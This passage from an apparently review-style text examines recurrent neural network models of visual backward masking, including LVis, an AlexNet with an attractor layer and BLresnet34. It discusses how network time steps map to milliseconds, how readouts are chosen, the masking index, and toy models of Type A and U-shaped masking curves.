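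Holding the target on for the whole run avoids this loss and resembles the training. But masked trials then differ from unmasked ones both in losing the target and in gaining a rival picture, and either could cause a drop in accuracy. Grey is the better control for masking experiments, and a held target is useful mainly as an upper limit on what the network can do with the target.

Some simulations leave out the mask. In one of their analyses, Sörensen and colleagues showed each network an unmasked picture and tested whether its answers at early steps resembled those of people who saw a mask, and its answers at late steps those of people who did not. This followed an earlier study that used shallow and deep feedforward networks for the same purpose. The method is a reasonable way to find out which pictures need more processing, but it assumes the interruption account, in which the mask stops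 processing, instead of testing it.

Tang and colleagues took another shortcut, which keeps the mask but confines it to one layer. They started from AlexNet with its feedforward weights fixed, and added connections among the 4,096 units of its last layer before the readout. These connections made the layer a Hopfield network, in which activity moves towards certain stable patterns, here the responses to whole objects. A picture of a partly visible object set the starting pattern, the layer updated itself for 2 to 256 steps, and then the mask's features entered from the layer below. Because target and mask interact only within this layer, the model cannot reproduce the situation Lamme describes, in which a lower area responds to the mask while a higher area still responds to the target.

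BLnet, BLnext and BLresnet were trained only on still pictures. Their response to a mask, which arrives while activity from the first picture remains, is therefore a by-product of weights learned for another purpose. If a network shows human-like masking, the match is more informative because the network wasn't trained to produce it. But people learn to see in a moving world, so when a network fails to match them, the fault may lie in its training rather than its connections. Sörensen and colleagues kept to still pictures so that they could compare their networks with BLnet, and they expect training on sequences or videos to improve the match.

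### Steps and milliseconds

Experimenters who test people with partly hidden objects typically start the mask 25 to 150 ms after the picture, according to *Recurrent connections facilitate occluded object recognition by explaining-away*. To give a network the same delays, called stimulus onset asynchronies (SOAs), a modeller would have to know how long each of its time steps lasts. Tang and colleagues write that "we cannot directly compare SOAs in milliseconds to time steps in the model", and they claim only a qualitative resemblance.

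Two ways of converting BLnet's time steps to milliseconds give durations that differ about sevenfold. Suppose, following Lamme's figure, that a signal needs 10 ms to climb one level. BLnet passes the picture through all seven layers at each step, so if a step is a full sweep, it lasts about 70 ms. Eight steps then last 560 ms, and even an SOA of two steps is 140 ms, where masks have little effect on people. If a step is instead the time a signal needs to cross one connection, it lasts 10 ms, eight steps last 80 ms, and an SOA of two steps is 20 ms.

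In the first convention, which Spoerer and colleagues call "engineering" time, feedforward connections take no time and recurrent ones take one step. In "biological" time, every connection takes one step. For a network with only lateral loops, like BLnet, the two conventions give the same computation, except that biological time delays each layer's activity by one step for each layer below it. Results from such a network therefore can't show which convention is right.

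With top-down recurrence, a signal that goes up one layer and back down takes one step in engineering time but two in biological time, and longer loops widen the difference. In biological time, feedback about the target is therefore more likely to reach a lower layer after the mask has replaced the target there, which is the conflict on which the recurrent account of masking depends. In engineering time, every layer updates only once per full sweep, so the mask reaches the top and bottom of the network in the same step, and the bottom never receives the mask while the top still receives the target. Simulations in engineering time may therefore underestimate how much a mask disrupts feedback. Sörensen and colleagues list the full-sweep update as a limitation of BLresnet and suggest adding realistic conduction delays, which would give its output finer temporal resolution.

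A modeller can also try to estimate the exchange rate between network steps and milliseconds from human data. Sörensen and colleagues showed BLnext and 36 people the same streams of pictures. For each human presentation time, they found the number of steps per picture at which the network's trial-by-trial evidence for a target correlated best with how often people reported one. At 13 ms per picture, the best match was six steps. When they added adaptation, which suppresses recently active units, the best match fell to two steps. The rate also depends on the measure. At two steps per picture, the adapted network had a d′ of about 1. People's d′ was close to that at 40 ms per picture, but only about 0.5 at 13 ms.

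The same 13 ms presentation matched six steps or two in networks with the same trained weights, which is a strong reason not to convert steps to milliseconds. Sörensen and colleagues make only the weaker claim that longer human presentations should match more steps. This held for BLnext but not for BLnet, which they reset for each new picture.

### Continuous time and connection delays

The alternative is to put milliseconds into the equations from the start. Gutzen and Lindsay (2025), in *Modeling Dynamical Vision*, present a software toolbox called DynVision that does this. In their networks the activity r of a unit changes continuously:

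τ · dr/dt = −r + Φ[f(t, r)]

Here f is the total input that the unit receives from the picture and from other units, Φ is a nonlinear function, and τ is the time constant, which sets how sluggish the unit is. Left without input, its activity decays towards zero. A computer cannot run continuous time, so the program advances in small steps of length dt:

r(t) = r(t − dt) + (dt/τ) · ( −r(t − dt) + Φ[f(t − dt, r)] )

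Suppose τ is 10 ms, dt is 2 ms and the input term is fixed at 1. The unit's activity approaches 1 gradually, reaching 0.2 after 2 ms, 0.36 after 4 ms and 0.67 after 10 ms. If dt is 10 ms instead, the unit jumps to 1 in a single step. When dt equals τ, the old activity cancels out of the equation and r(t) is Φ[f]. BLnet uses this kind of update. A network with ordinary steps therefore behaves like a continuous one whose step is as long as its time constant. That step is too coarse to represent an SOA of 20 ms unless the time constant is 20 ms or shorter.

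DynVision also lets the modeller set separate delays for feedforward and recurrent connections. With a feedforward delay of 10 ms, a mask would reach the fourth layer 30 ms after it reached the first, and until then the fourth layer would still be receiving the target's signals. A feedforward delay of zero restores engineering time. By varying the delays while keeping the weights and images fixed, the modeller can test how much of a masking curve depends on the timing of signals.

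Training with steps of about 1 ms takes a lot of computation, because backpropagation through time then needs tens or hundreds of copies of the network. Gutzen and Lindsay trained four-layer networks for 20 steps on CIFAR100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, then tested them for 60 steps with the picture on for the first 26. All the networks remained stable. The rise and fall of activity most resembled recordings from electrodes on the human brain in the network whose lateral connections linked every feature with every other. Comparisons like this could justify a choice of τ.

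However, a network may not be stable outside its trained range. The *DynVision* page on Hugging Face, which hosts the trained models, warns that the networks are sensitive to their time settings and may behave unexpectedly when a user changes them. The page's example network has 20 steps with dt set to 2. If the unit is milliseconds, the network was trained on only 40 ms of simulated time, less than half of the roughly 100 ms over which masks affect people.

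### Readouts

A network produces an output at every step, and the modeller has to turn this series into one response. The simplest way is to take the output at the last step. Spoerer and colleagues compared this with averaging the outputs up to the answer. On still pictures the average was more accurate, because the output at a single step got slightly worse towards the end of the run. They also tried stopping each trial once the entropy of the output, a measure of uncertainty, fell below a threshold, which matters mainly for modelling reaction times.

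On a masked trial, averaging the network's outputs over time is a risky readout. The average includes outputs from before the mask arrived, which protect the target from masking. It also blends the target's outputs with the mask's, so any masking it shows could come from the readout alone. Reading only the last step avoids this, but the result then depends on how long the mask has been on when the run ends.

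A network has one output for each category in its training set, but people in masking experiments choose among only a few answers, such as bird, cat, fire hydrant, frisbee and suitcase. To match this five-way task, Sörensen and colleagues replaced the network's output layer with five new units and trained them on ordinary photographs of the five categories. They repeated this ten times from different random starting weights to see how much the result depended on chance. The training photographs and test pictures came from different collections, so the new units could not simply learn the test set.

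Retraining is impractical if the category changes on every trial, as it did in the picture streams, where people looked for "flowers" on one trial and "smiling couple" on the next. Sörensen and colleagues instead made a prototype for each cue. They collected several hundred pictures from an online image search, ran them through the network and averaged the outputs for the ten most relevant to get the prototype. At every step of a trial, they correlated the network's output with the prototype for that trial's cue, and they used the peak correlation as that trial's evidence that the target had appeared.

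To get a sensitivity from the peaks, they compared trials with and without a target. Let A be the chance that a randomly chosen target trial has a higher peak than a randomly chosen trial without one (the area under what signal-detection researchers call the ROC curve). Then

d′ = √2 · z(A)

If the peaks carry no information, A is 0.5 and d′ is 0. If A is 0.76, z(A) is about 0.71 and d′ is about 1. This puts the network and the human observers on the same scale, although the people answered yes or no and the network produced only a number per trial.

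One step in the procedure favours the network. The researchers chose the relevant search results by ranking them by closeness to the average of the target picture and a similar picture from the same trial. Without some ranking, a cue such as "ranger" would have mixed pictures of a football team, a profession and a type of car. But the ranking biased the network's prototype towards the picture it had to find, while people had only the words of the cue. This helps every network in the comparison, so it affects the absolute match with human d′ more than the order of the networks.

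The peak suits a stream, where the question is whether the target appeared at any moment. It is less suitable for a single masked target, because the evidence for the target may peak before the mask arrives, and the mask then cannot lower the score.

### The masking index

With accuracy in hand at several SOAs, Tang and colleagues reduce the whole curve to one number for each picture:

masking index = 1 − normalised area under the curve of accuracy against SOA

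Normalising means dividing the area by the width of the SOA range, so perfect accuracy at every SOA gives an area of 1 and an index of 0. Their task had five categories, so guessing gives an accuracy of 0.2 at every SOA and the maximum index of 0.8.

Suppose people recognise a picture on 40% of trials at an SOA of 25 ms, 70% at 50 ms, 90% at 100 ms and 100% at 150 ms. With accuracy written as a proportion, the area under straight lines joining these points is 101.25 ms. Dividing by the 125 ms range gives 0.81, and subtracting that from 1 gives an index of 0.19. In the real data, one partly visible object had an index of 3% and another rendering of the same object had 20%. Tang and colleagues found that pictures with a higher index tended to evoke later responses at two recording sites in the brains of epilepsy patients. The correlation was modest (r = 0.37), and the behavioural and neural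 data came from different people.

The index uses only masked trials, so a picture that people find hard even without a mask will get a high index. Tang and colleagues adjusted for picture difficulty in their correlation. A more important limit for a simulation is that the index doesn't capture the shape of the masking curve. Accuracies of 40%, 60% and 80% at three equally spaced SOAs (a Type A curve) give an index of 0.4, and so do accuracies of 80%, 40% and 80% (Type B). A network could therefore match people's masking index on every picture and still have a masking curve of the wrong shape. The index also depends on the range of SOAs, which the modeller chooses in steps for a network, so the network's index can be similar to people's because of a lucky choice of range.

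### A worked example with two units

A toy model with two units makes these choices concrete. It is an illustration and does not describe any published network. Unit T responds to the target and unit M to the mask. Each keeps 90% of its activity from one step to the next, and each inhibits the other by half of its activity:

T(t) = 0.9 · T(t−1) + target input − 0.5 · M(t−1)

M(t) = 0.9 · M(t−1) + mask input − 0.5 · T(t−1)

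Both units start at 0 and never go below it. An input is 1 while its picture is on. The target comes on at step 1 and stays on until the mask replaces it. The mask then stays on. At an SOA of 1, T is 1 at the first step. At the second step, T falls to 0.9 and M rises to 0.5. At the third, T is 0.56 and M is 1.0, and T is 0 by the fifth.

| SOA (steps) | T at step 8, no mask | T at step 8, mask | Highest T, with or without mask |
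|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.48 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 1.01 | 0 | 1.90 |
| 3 | 1.60 | 1.59 | 2.71 |
| 4 | 2.26 | 2.26 | 3.44 |

The mask eliminates the target's activity at the two shortest SOAs and barely reduces it at the longer ones, which is a Type A pattern. M can rise from zero only when T is below 2, because the mask's input to M is 1 and T inhibits M by half of T's value. At an SOA of 2, T has reached only 1.9 when the mask arrives, so M starts to rise. At an SOA of 3, T has reached 2.71 and keeps M at zero until step 7.

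The table also shows how much the result depends on the readout. If the modeller takes the peak of T instead of its value at step 8, the mask has no effect at any SOA. If the run lasts until step 13, M has time to grow, and the target with an SOA of 3 also disappears (0 with the mask, 0.94 without).

Scoring masking by subtraction can also mislead. As a proportion of the unmasked value, the loss is 100%, 100%, less than 1% and 0, so the mask removes all the activity at both of the short SOAs. Subtracting the masked value from the unmasked one gives losses of 0.48, 1.01, 0.01 and 0, which looks like a Type B curve with the strongest masking at an SOA of 2. The loss is larger there only because a longer target had built up more activity.

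Target duration and SOA increase together in this example, as they do in Tang and colleagues' design. If the target instead lasts one step at every SOA, with a blank screen until the mask, T at step 8 is 0 for every SOA from 1 to 5 and 0.13 at an SOA of 6, compared with 0.48 without a mask. The curve is still Type A, but it now rises only because a later mask has less time to act before the readout. The protection at an SOA of 3 in the table came from the longer target.

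The two units sit in the same layer and inhibit each other directly. There is no higher layer, so the mask has no feedback to interrupt. Lateral competition alone is enough to produce a Type A curve, so a modeller who gets one from a network with both lateral and top-down loops cannot attribute it to the top-down loops without removing them and rerunning the trials.

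## Recurrent networks that were shown a target and then a mask

In the two-unit example, the mask removed the target's activity by inhibiting it, and there was no feedback to interrupt. In a full recognition network, it can likewise be unclear whether a mask works by inhibition or by interrupting feedback. Modellers have placed the recurrent connections between neighbouring layers, within one layer near the top, or within every layer. In all three cases the mask made the target harder to recognise, and more so when it appeared earlier. The networks match human results less closely on how long the mask remains effective and on what happens when no mask follows.

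### Feedback that strengthens a weak picture

In *The Limits of Feedforward Vision* (2012), Wyatte, Curran and O'Reilly hypothesized that feedback helps with recognizing objects that are partly covered or very faint. Early visual areas respond weakly to such objects, so the first pass brings the higher areas a weak signal that fits several objects. If the higher areas then excite the lower-level features of the most likely object, those features respond more strongly and send a stronger signal back up. Repeated exchanges make one object stand out, and a clear picture needs few of them. A mask that cuts this process short should therefore impair recognition of covered and faint objects more than recognition of clear ones.

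Their network, LVis, has layers that stand for V1 (3,600 units), V2 and V4 together (2,880 units), the inferior temporal cortex (200 units) and a set of categories. Neighbouring layers have excitatory connections in both directions. Feedforward connections generally supply 80–90% of a layer's input, and feedback supplies the rest. To keep activity from spreading everywhere, a rule called k-winners-take-all leaves on only the most active units in each layer, generally 10–20%.

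The network learned six categories from 980 pictures and then correctly named 91% of pictures of objects it had not been trained on. On a masked trial, Wyatte and colleagues held the target at the input for a number of model steps (cycles). They then replaced it with a mask until cycle 50, when they took the most active category unit as the network's answer. Activity from the target stayed in the network and mixed with the activity the mask evoked.

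They ran the same experiment on people and included 16 of them in the final analysis. Each had to say whether a picture showed a cannon, car, fish, gun, key or trumpet. All six lie horizontally, so people could not tell them apart by their general orientation. The picture was on for 100 ms, and on masked trials a jumble of patches from the object pictures replaced it for another 100 ms. In the control condition, soft grey blobs covered about 20% of the picture. In the occlusion condition they covered about 50%, and in the contrast condition the picture had a quarter of its normal contrast. The researchers left pictures that were both heavily covered and faint out of the main analysis because people did so badly on them.

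The mask lowered accuracy even in the control condition (p = 0.01), and it lowered accuracy more for heavily covered objects (p = 0.03) and faint objects (p < 0.001) than for the controls. The evidence is much stronger for faint objects, and the result for covered objects would be worth repeating, since it rests on p = 0.03 with 16 people. *Recurrent issues with deep neural network models of visual recognition* offers some support from a wider range of difficulties, applying 17 manipulations to pictures and splitting them by how well people did. The mask lowered accuracy in the eight hard conditions (p = 0.002) but not detectably in the nine easy ones (p = 0.2). Because these are two separate tests, they do not directly show that the mask did more harm in the hard group.

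A pattern like this can also arise if the easy pictures give people more information than they need, so that they can lose some of it without making errors. Wyatte and colleagues reply that their control condition was not at ceiling, since the mask had an effect there. They add that their network predicts a kind of ceiling anyway, because it has nearly finished recognising a clear picture by the time the mask arrives. This explanation fits the data, but it also means that we cannot use the data to tell this ceiling from one with another cause. A feedforward system that is slow with poor pictures would produce the same pattern.

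### How closely LVis matched people

Wyatte and colleagues tried different mask onsets and kept the one that best reproduced the size of the mask's effect in the three conditions, which was 25 cycles. They made no assumption about how long a cycle lasts. With this onset, the mask had a larger effect on covered and faint pictures, as it did in people. The network recognised faint pictures less well than people did, with or without the mask, although the size of the masking effect was similar. Raising the network's contrast to 40% would have brought its accuracy closer to people's. The researchers also had the network vote over seven slightly shifted, scaled and rotated versions of each picture, which added 3–4 percentage points to its accuracy.

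The network could have failed to reproduce three masking effects with one fitted number, the mask onset, but this is a weak test. Better evidence comes from simulations that varied the mask onset from 20 to 35 cycles, the covered area from 0 to 50% and the contrast from 100% down to 20%. Across these ranges, the mask impaired recognition more when more of the picture was covered or its contrast was lower, so this ordering did not depend on the fitted onset. Masking also weakened as the mask came later, as in a Type A curve, but the human experiment had only one SOA, so there was no human curve to compare with the network's.

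The simulation probably inflates the network's masking effect because, unlike the experiment, it showed the target for less time on masked trials. People saw the target for 100 ms whether or not a mask followed, while the network saw it for all 50 cycles without a mask and only 25 with one.

The prediction about contrast also depended on how the input was preprocessed. Wyatte's (2010) master's thesis, *Recurrent processing during object reocognition*, described an earlier experiment that varied only occlusion and had some results near the floor. One of the thesis's figure titles lists "No Mask x Contrast interaction" among the network's general predictions, apparently the opposite of what the 2012 paper reports. The network normally rescales its filtered input to fill the available range, which would undo a reduction in contrast, so lower contrast should not make masked pictures harder to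 recognise. The 2012 simulations left out this step, which may explain the change.

### What the feedback did in LVis

To see what the mask disrupted, Wyatte and colleagues recorded each layer's response to an uncovered picture. They then showed the same picture with parts covered and, at every cycle, measured the cosine similarity between the layer's activity and its response to the uncovered picture. Cosine similarity is 1 when the two patterns are identical.

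With 20% of the picture covered, the inferior temporal and category layers quickly reached patterns close to the stored ones. A mask at cycle 20 changed activity in the V2/V4 layer but not in the higher layers, and the network still gave the right answer. With 50% covered, the exchange between the inferior temporal and V2/V4 layers began only shortly after cycle 20. A mask then prevented the higher layers from completing the pattern, and the network failed.

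This is close to the conflict between areas that Lamme describes, but in LVis the conflict is harmful only if the higher layer has not settled and still needs input from lower layers when the mask arrives.

Wyatte and colleagues also removed the feedback by setting its weights to zero. Activity then levelled off soon after the first response, and the inferior temporal layer no longer completed the pattern of a half-covered object. They conclude that a purely feedforward network would gain nothing from extra time and so would not show the interaction between masking and degradation. The evidence does not quite support this, because they made the comparison without a mask and removed the feedback from a network that had learned with it, so the remaining weights were not suited to working alone. They could have tested the claim directly by masking both the network with its feedback removed and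 another that had learned without feedback.

The k-winners-take-all rule is a reason to want those runs. When the mask replaces the target, units that respond to the mask become more active and push the target's units out of the small group that the rule allows to stay active. This would happen even without feedback. Wyatte and colleagues argue that inhibition did not cause the masking in their experiment. Pattern masks cover the same place as the target, and neurons high in the visual system respond to large parts of the scene, so they think inhibition between neighbouring positions should play little part. They concede that they did not design the experiment to rule inhibition out. Their argument concerns inhibition between positions, but the competition in LVis is between features and does not need the mask to fall beside the target.

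A better argument for these recurrent networks concerns whether feedback amplifies or suppresses activity. In predictive coding, a rival theory, higher areas send down a prediction and lower areas pass up only what it fails to explain. A covered or faint object should differ more from stored memories, so under this theory it should evoke more activity. Recordings from monkeys show less activity for such objects, and a gradual rise as processing continues. This supports a network in which feedback amplifies weak signals, but it does not show that a mask works by stopping the amplification.

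### Accuracy against SOA for partly visible objects

Tang and colleagues collected human data at several SOAs, which LVis lacked. Twenty-one people sorted pictures of 325 objects into animals, chairs, faces, fruits and vehicles. Most of the pictures showed only randomly chosen parts of the object.

With a grey screen in place of the mask, people were right on 80% of trials when about 35% of the object was visible, and on 59% when about 10% was visible. Showing the picture longer, up to 150 ms, helped only a little. With the mask, accuracy depended much more on the SOA. The mask impaired recognition of whole objects only at the shortest SOA, but of partly visible objects at SOAs up to 100 ms.

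The researchers found the same effect when a black surface hid part of the object, although people found these pictures easier than ones with parts missing. The effect also appeared with invented shapes that nobody had seen before, so the extra processing that the mask cuts short does not seem to depend on years of experience with a kind of object.

A picture's masking index had a correlation of 0.37 with the delay of the brain's response (p = 0.004). The masking data came from 33 people and the delays from two electrodes, with 76 and 82 pictures of the kind of object to which each electrode responded most strongly. There was no such correlation for other kinds of object (p = 0.33), which makes it less likely that hard pictures simply slow everything down. The index accounts for only about 14% of the variation in delay, but the true link could be stronger because each delay came from a single,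 noisy trial.

Tang and colleagues used AlexNet to help explain where the delays come from. They measured how far the missing parts moved each picture's representation away from the average for whole objects of its category. The brain tended to respond later when the representation had moved further, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.30 in two of the network's layers. These correlations held after the researchers controlled for the masking index and for how much of the object was visible. A process that has to bring a distorted representation back to its normal place would take longer when the distortion was larger, and they built such a process into AlexNet's last layer before the readout.

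### Attractors in one layer

The Hopfield layer that Tang and colleagues added to AlexNet settles because a quantity called energy, computed from the activity of the whole layer, falls as the units update and cannot fall for ever. Each whole object supplied one of the stable patterns, which are called attractors. The activity h of the layer's units followed

h(t) = clip[ W · h(t−1) ]

where W holds the weights of the loops and clip limits each value to the range from −1 to 1. The starting pattern h(0) was AlexNet's response to the partly visible object, with every value set to one of two levels. Tang and colleagues fixed W from the whole objects alone, so nothing in the loops was adjusted to partly visible pictures. The network did, however, have whole objects in store, whereas the people in the experiment had never seen these particular pictures.

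Without a mask, the network ran until no unit changed sign, then correctly classified 57% of the partly visible objects, well above AlexNet without the loops. As the network ran, its pattern of errors across objects became more like people's, although people remained much better at faces.

On masked trials, AlexNet's response to the mask entered the layer partway through the trial, and the researchers read the answer from activity that combined target and mask. The network was right on 58% of trials when the mask came after 256 steps and on 37% when it came after 2 steps. Guessing gives 20%, so the early mask removed 21 of the network's 38 percentage points above chance.

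An invented unit shows why the timing matters. Its activity should end at 1 for the correct object and at −1 for a rival. At each step the activity is multiplied by 1.5, within limits of −1 and 1, and the mask subtracts 0.5 once. A partly visible object starts the unit at 0.2, and without a mask it reaches 0.3, 0.45, 0.675 and 1 over the next four steps. A mask after two steps lowers it from 0.45 to −0.05, and it then falls to −1, the wrong object. A mask after three steps lowers it from 0.675 to 0.175, and it then rises to 1. If a clearer object starts the unit at 0.6, even an immediate mask leaves it at 0.1, and it still rises to 1. The unit therefore shows both human effects, since the mask does less harm when it arrives later and more harm when the picture is poor.

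An attractor network can also keep processing without a picture on the screen. The target sets the starting pattern, and without a mask the network reaches the same answer whether the target appeared briefly or for a long time. This fits the human finding that accuracy rises only slightly with longer presentation when a grey screen follows. It also means that the mask caused all of the accuracy loss at 2 steps, both by cutting processing short and by adding noise to the final pattern. The two accuracies do not show how much each effect contributed.

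Tang and colleagues matched the direction of the human effect but not its time scale. To plot both curves on one graph, they placed step 0 at 25 ms and step 256 at 150 ms and spaced the other steps evenly between them. Each step then lasts about half a millisecond, and 2 steps correspond to an SOA of 26 ms. Because they fixed both ends in advance, the graph can show little except that both curves rise.

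The middle of the curve does not obviously fit the human data. By step 16, an SOA of about 33 ms on the paper's scale, the network's representation of partly visible chairs already largely overlapped with that of whole chairs. People were still losing accuracy to the mask at 100 ms, or about step 154. If chairs are typical, the mask stops affecting the network much earlier than it stops affecting people. Stretching the early steps and squeezing the late ones could improve the fit, but the shape of the curve would then come from the modeller rather than the network.

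The network is also simpler than the explanation it was meant to support. In their earlier study of fragmentary objects, Tang and colleagues attributed masking to a mismatch between early and higher visual areas. The network has recurrent connections in only one layer, so it cannot reproduce that mismatch. Tang and colleagues call it a minimal first step and a proof of principle, which is fair because it shows that some form of recurrence can complete a pattern and that a mask can stop that process.

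### Loops within every layer

Sörensen and colleagues showed BLresnet34 cut-out objects on plain or patterned backgrounds, followed by a mask, and compared its performance with existing data from 60 people. The network's recurrent connections are all lateral. The mask harmed recognition more when the background was complex. The results appear in a thesis chapter listed as a paper in preparation, so a journal had not reviewed them at that stage.

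The researchers tracked the network's output for the correct category at each step, so their measure is closer to confidence than to percentage correct. After a two-step target, the output rose for one more step before falling if a blank followed, but fell immediately if a mask followed. After an eight-step target, the output fell with or without a mask, but faster with one. The mask therefore made more difference after a brief target than after a long one, as it does in people. The target's duration and the SOA changed together, so the result does not show which of the two protected the long target.

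Sörensen and colleagues conclude that lateral loops are enough for masking, without top-down recurrence. Their network supports this, as does the one with attractors in a single layer. However, the loops don't have to do much to produce masking, because a new picture that adds its own activity will weaken any fading trace of the target, whatever the loops are computing. The steep fall after an eight-step target, even with a blank screen, suggests that part of the loss is ordinary fading.

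### After the target disappears

BLresnet34 differs most clearly from people on trials without a mask. People who saw a picture for 34 ms and then a blank did as well as the network does after processing a picture for more than five steps. The network improves for only one step on these trials, which is far too little to match them. People evidently keep extracting information from a picture after it disappears, while this network barely does. If a mask stops that extra processing in people, the network lacks most of the processing that a mask would stop.

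Sörensen and colleagues suspect that top-down recurrence is what is missing. They think lateral loops contribute most early on and while the input is changing quickly. Top-down loops would take over later, when no new input competes with the picture, and strengthen its representation much as attention does. They point to signs of top-down processing in recordings from people who looked at still pictures for as long as 500 ms. But those pictures stayed on the screen, so the recordings do not show that top-down loops can preserve a representation after the picture disappears.

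The attractor network is evidence against the strong form of this explanation. Its only loops run within one layer, yet it completes a target that is no longer shown, without feedback from higher layers. Lateral loops can evidently maintain an image if their weights create stable patterns. Training did not require BLresnet34 to learn such weights, because the photograph always stayed on. A network with the same loops might close the gap if it were trained on images that sometimes disappear before it has to answer. This would be easier to test than adding a new set of connections.

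Two further explanations don't involve loops. Because activity in the eye outlasts a flash, the human cortex may receive the target for longer than 34 ms, whereas the network receives it for exactly two steps. Two steps may also be too few to represent 34 ms. If 34 ms corresponded to five or six steps, the network would match human accuracy without having to improve after the target went off. The masked trials could test this, because the same number of steps would also have to reproduce the lower human accuracy with a mask.

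### The three simulations compared

The networks differ in where their loops are and where the mask enters. LVis and BLresnet34 receive the mask at the input, while the attractor network receives it directly in the layer with the loops.

| Simulation | Where the recurrence sits | What the mask does | What matches people | What does not match, or was not tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LVis (Wyatte and colleagues) | Top-down, between neighbouring layers | Lowers accuracy, most of all for covered and faint objects | Size of the mask's effect in three conditions, once mask onset is fitted | Accuracy for faint pictures is too low; people were tested at one SOA only |
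| AlexNet with attractors (Tang and colleagues) | Lateral, in one layer near the top | Lowers accuracy from 58% (mask after 256 steps) to 37% (after 2) | Accuracy rises with SOA | Time scale; shape of the curve |
| BLresnet34 (Sörensen and colleagues) | Lateral, within every layer | Lowers the output for the target's category, more after 2 steps of target than after 8 | A brief target is more vulnerable than a long one | Improvement after the target disappears; no human curve across SOAs |

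In each case, the researchers either chose how many milliseconds a step represents with the masking result in mind, or did not need to choose. A harder test would set the length of a step from one human result and use it to predict another. The published numbers allow a rough version. If 25 cycles of LVis stand for the 100 ms of Wyatte and colleagues' experiment, a cycle lasts 4 ms, and a mask at cycle 20 arrives at 80 ms. A mask at that point can stop LVis from recognizing even lightly covered objects, but Tang and colleagues' participants had trouble recognizing whole objects only at the shortest SOA, 25 ms.

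This need not count heavily against LVis. The two groups used different pictures and masks, a lightly covered object differs from a whole one, and a mask at 100 ms still reduced people's accuracy somewhat in Wyatte and colleagues' control condition. The comparison would be fair if someone ran LVis with 4 ms cycles on Tang and colleagues' pictures and masks at all of their SOAs, without refitting the cycle length.

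## The U-shaped masking curve and the models that produce it

In the simulations so far, later masks did less harm. Most models that hold a trace of the target behave this way, because less of the trace remains for a later mask to disturb. A Type B curve is harder for these models to produce, because over part of its range a later mask does more harm, even though the observer has had more time to process the target before the mask appears.

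Simple fusion, like simple interruption, predicts a Type A curve. If the visual system fused target and mask into one picture, the fusion would be most complete, and masking strongest, when the two appeared at the same time.

Fusion may still play a part, because a metacontrast mask does not cover the target, so fusing the two can make the target easier to see. *Metacontrast masking of symmetric stimuli* mentions cases in which this happens at SOAs of 0–20 ms because target and mask fit together into one object. This suggests that the U could combine two processes, one that helps less as SOA grows and one that helps more. Suppose observers detect the target as part of a joint figure with a probability of 90% at an SOA of 0, 30% at 50 ms and 0 at 100 ms, and as a separate event with probabilities of 0, 30% and 90% at the same SOAs. If either is enough and the two are independent, observers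 detect the target on 90%, 51% and 90% of trials. *Visual backward masking* divides explanations of the curve into those that combine two processes like this and those that rely on one.

### Mask blocking

Most of the one-process models share a mechanism that Gregory Francis, who built several of them, named mask blocking. When the target and mask appear together, a strong response to the target keeps the mask's signals out. As the response fades, the mask's signals can get in and disrupt it. If the mask comes very late, its signals still get in, but little of the response is left to disrupt.

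A small calculation, invented for illustration, shows how this makes a U. The target's activity starts at 8 and halves at every step, so undisturbed it adds up to 16. A brief mask of strength m arrives when the activity is x. The target blocks an amount of the mask equal to x, and the rest, m − x, gets through (nothing gets through if x is larger than m). The mask then removes the fraction (m − x)/m of the activity still to come, which is 2x. So

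loss = 2x · (1 − x/m)

| SOA (steps) | Target activity x | Loss, mask strength 4 | Loss, mask strength 8 | Loss, mask strength 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 0% | 0% | 50% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% | 25% | 38% |
| 2 | 2 | 13% | 19% | 22% |
| 3 | 1 | 9% | 11% | 12% |
| 4 | 0.5 | 5% | 6% | 6% |

The loss peaks when the target's activity has fallen to half the mask's strength. With a stronger mask, the target's activity reaches that point sooner, so the dip moves to shorter SOAs, and at a strength of 16 the curve is Type A. People show the same shift when the mask's energy rises relative to the target's.

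The formula also predicts that the curves for a weak and a strong mask never cross, because a larger m gives a larger loss at every SOA. According to Hermens and colleagues, Francis and Herzog showed in 2004 that models of this family generally make this prediction when only the mask changes, so Type B masking should be weaker than Type A masking at every SOA. Francis and Herzog also found human curves that do cross. This is the best evidence against a single blocking process, and Hermens and colleagues suggest that at least two separate mechanisms may be involved.

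### Lateral inhibition: Bridgeman and Francis

Bruce Bridgeman published one of the first of these models in 1971. It has a single layer of units that inhibit one another with a strength that depends on the distance between them. The target sets off a pattern of activity that keeps reverberating after the target has gone, because each unit's activity changes how much it inhibits its neighbours, which changes their activity in turn. When the mask appears alongside, its inhibition spreads to the target's units and distorts what remains of the pattern. The observer's answer depends on the activity summed over a period that Bridgeman varied to represent easy and hard tasks.

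Francis's 1997 model has six layers and focuses on edges. In the model, a target stays visible only while the network sustains signals about its boundaries, and lateral inhibition from the mask's boundaries ends those signals early. The model can in principle take two-dimensional images, but it requires so much computation that modellers often reduce the input to one dimension.

Bridgeman compared the two models in 2001. Both produced the basic metacontrast effect, and both depended on activity that reverberates after the target has gone. When observers adopt a lax criterion and report a target on slight evidence, their metacontrast curve becomes monotonic. Bridgeman could reproduce this by changing how long the reverberation lasted, but Francis's model did not show it. Neither model could explain the effects of practice or attention, which Bridgeman thought involve higher levels of processing.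 He was comparing his own model with a rival, but the failure he admitted in both mattered most in later arguments.

### Two channels

Breitmeyer and Ganz proposed a different mechanism in 1976, and Öğmen later formulated it mathematically. In this account, a stimulus sends signals along two pathways, a fast one that responds briefly to its onset and a slow one that gives a sustained response to its shape. The mask's fast signals can catch up with the target's slow ones and inhibit them.

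To see how the U arises, suppose the fast signals take 50 ms to reach the place where they meet the slow ones, and the slow ones take 100 ms (both numbers are invented). At an SOA of 0, the mask's fast burst arrives 50 ms before the target's slow signals and has largely passed when they come. At an SOA of 50 ms, both arrive at 100 ms and masking is strongest. At an SOA of 150 ms, the burst arrives 100 ms after the slow signals, which have already had much of their effect. The SOA of the dip is the difference between the two delays.

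This mechanism is clear and needs no feedback, but it depends on a burst from the mask's onset arriving at the right moment. Later experiments challenged that assumption.

### A layout as well as a delay

Most of these models say little about the mask's shape. Some of them reduce the target to the input of a single detector. Hermens and colleagues wanted one model for both the shape of the mask and its timing. Theirs has two sheets of units, excitatory and inhibitory, each laid out like the visual field. Each sheet follows the same kind of equation:

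τ · dA/dt = −A + h( excitation from nearby units − inhibition from a wider area + stimulus )

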